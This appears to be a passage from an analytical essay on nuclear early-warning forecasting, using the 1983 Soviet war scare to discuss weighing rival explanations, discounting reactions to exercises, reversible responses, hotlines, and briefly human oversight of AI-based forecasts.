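The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board recommended that analysts give leaders every major explanation of the evidence, rather than a single firm conclusion like that of the 1984 estimates of Soviet fears. For each explanation, analysts would include a rough probability, such as "slightly better than even", and an assessment of the danger to the United States of wrongly rejecting it.

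The Board suggested that Soviet talk of war might have been propaganda against new American weapons, a product of rivalries within the Kremlin, or a sign of real fear. Suppose analysts had given these explanations probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and rated the harm from wrongly rejecting each at 1, 2 and 20. Multiplying probability by harm gives 0.5, 0.6 and 4. Real fear would be the least likely explanation but would deserve the most attention, because a government that wrongly dismissed it might hold a provocative exercise.

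The weights in such a calculation are guesses, and the result depends on which explanations analysts include. If they added a 5% chance that the Soviet Union was planning an unprovoked attack, with a harm of 100, that explanation would score 5 and rank highest. Stronger defences would then seem the right response, even though reassurance would be better if the fear were real. The method cannot resolve this conflict, but it encourages leaders to look for steps that would be safe under both explanations.

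Balakrishnan and colleagues similarly recommend that analysts treat the outputs of AI systems as data points to compare with other evidence rather than as finished intelligence.

### Discounting reactions to one's own moves

Many indicators of attack are also normal reactions to the other side's exercises or alerts. Suppose a rival puts its bombers on alert before 90% of attacks, in 10% of ordinary weeks, and in 60% of the weeks after a large exercise by its neighbour. In an ordinary week, an alert multiplies the odds of an attack by nine, so a 1% chance becomes about 8%. After an exercise, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so a 1% chance becomes about 1.5%.

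A warning system should give less weight to a rival's reactions to a neighbour's military exercise, and should leave them out of any automatic total that could trigger a response. This is similar to giving less weight to crimes that police discover only because they patrolled an area heavily. Ignoring the reactions altogether would be risky, since the rival could use the exercise as cover for preparing a real attack.

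In June 1984 the director of the CIA, William Casey, proposed giving more weight to Soviet measures that required sacrifice than to angry speeches. For example, the Soviet Union had stopped using military transport to bring in the harvest. Such measures suggest that a government is serious, but they don't show whether it is afraid or preparing to attack.

### Limits on automatic and irreversible responses

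Under AIG's contracts, a lower credit rating triggered an immediate demand for cash. A military plan that tied a warning score directly to an alert would leave leaders equally little room for judgement. The danger is greatest when the warning is a technical error. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. An automatic rule would have raised the alert, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

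Requiring a person to make the decision helps only if that person has time and other evidence. The Board estimated that Soviet leaders would usually have had no more than ten minutes to choose a response after confirming an incoming attack. The requirement is therefore most useful earlier in a crisis, when officials can still question the forecast and wait for more information.

The first response to a warning should also be easy to reverse. A government can add reconnaissance flights, cancel leave, test communications or send an envoy, and stop if the danger passes. Germany's 1914 war plan was hard to reverse because mobilising meant sending troops into Luxembourg and Belgium almost at once. During Able Archer, General Perroots's advice to watch the situation rather than raise the alert level was a reversible response.

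Defensive steps that are easy to reverse can still alarm a rival. The KGB's list of indicators included civil defence measures and blood drives, so even preparing hospitals could have looked like preparation for an attack. Planners should compare each proposed step with what they know of the rival's warning system.

### Talking to the rival

A government can sometimes prevent a false forecast by explaining its actions in advance. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In 1986, 35 countries, including all members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, agreed in Stockholm to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops.

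Notification agreements leave gaps. A rule based on the number of troops would not have covered Able Archer, which mainly tested headquarters procedures. Notice must also reach the right people. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the message did not reach Russian radar crews, and their alarm went up to President Yeltsin.

Rivals may also refuse to talk or to believe what they hear. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, wondered why Soviet leaders had not raised their fears through diplomatic channels if those fears were real. Yet according to the Board, the Kremlin had shut out a personal emissary carrying a message from Reagan. The KGB also feared an attack disguised as an exercise, so advance notice of an exercise would not have been enough to reassure it.

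The Board recommended that the United States review how it managed its military exercises, and raised the possibility of talking with the Soviets about the war scare. Such talks are easier after a crisis than during one, and they can reveal which signs the other side found most threatening.

### The price of caution

The strongest objection to these measures is that a leader who waits for conditional forecasts, rival explanations and a telephone call may respond too late to a real attack. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that even a slightly earlier alert can let a government act before a crisis rather than react to it, and they cite the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example of the harm missed warnings can cause.

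How much caution is worth depends on the damage a surprise attack would do. Let q be the chance that an attack is coming whatever the government does. Suppose that mobilising at once saves 30 units of damage if it is coming. If it is not, mobilising has a 10% chance of provoking a war that costs 100 units, an expected loss of 10. Mobilising is better only if

30q > 10(1 − q),

which means that q must be above 25%. If the country's forces could survive a surprise attack so well that mobilising saved only 5 units, q would have to be above 67%.

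Soviet forces in the early 1980s were much closer to the first case. The Board reported that Soviet bombers would have needed many hours, perhaps days, to prepare for war, and that usually only about 15 to 18% of Soviet missile submarines were on patrol or on their way there. A Soviet commander who delayed would have risked losing most of these forces, so advice to stay calm would have been hard to follow.

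Several of these measures need not slow a response. Agencies can keep logs, change how they reward forecasters, and track outcomes as well as accuracy without holding back warnings. They can prepare conditional forecasts and lists of explanations before a crisis and update them as it develops. A hotline adds little delay if leaders can use it while their forces carry out reversible steps.

Other measures have drawbacks. Requiring a human decision can use up minutes that matter once missiles are in flight. Discounting a rival's reactions may hide real preparations, and starting with reversible steps may leave too little time for full mobilisation. Announcing exercises in advance lets a rival know when forces will be busy and makes it harder to test their readiness without warning. Withholding a response at random has the most serious drawback, because it deliberately leaves some warnings unanswered.

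Fybish and Susnjak propose choosing safeguards according to how strongly a model influences events and how much harm that influence could do. A forecast that guides food aid deliveries may need little more than a good log, while one that could put nuclear forces on alert justifies safeguards that cause some delay.

Governments can also make waiting less dangerous by protecting their forces, for example by keeping more submarines at sea or building stronger shelters for aircraft. This takes years, so it has to begin long before a crisis. A rival may see this protection as a sign that a government expects to fight.
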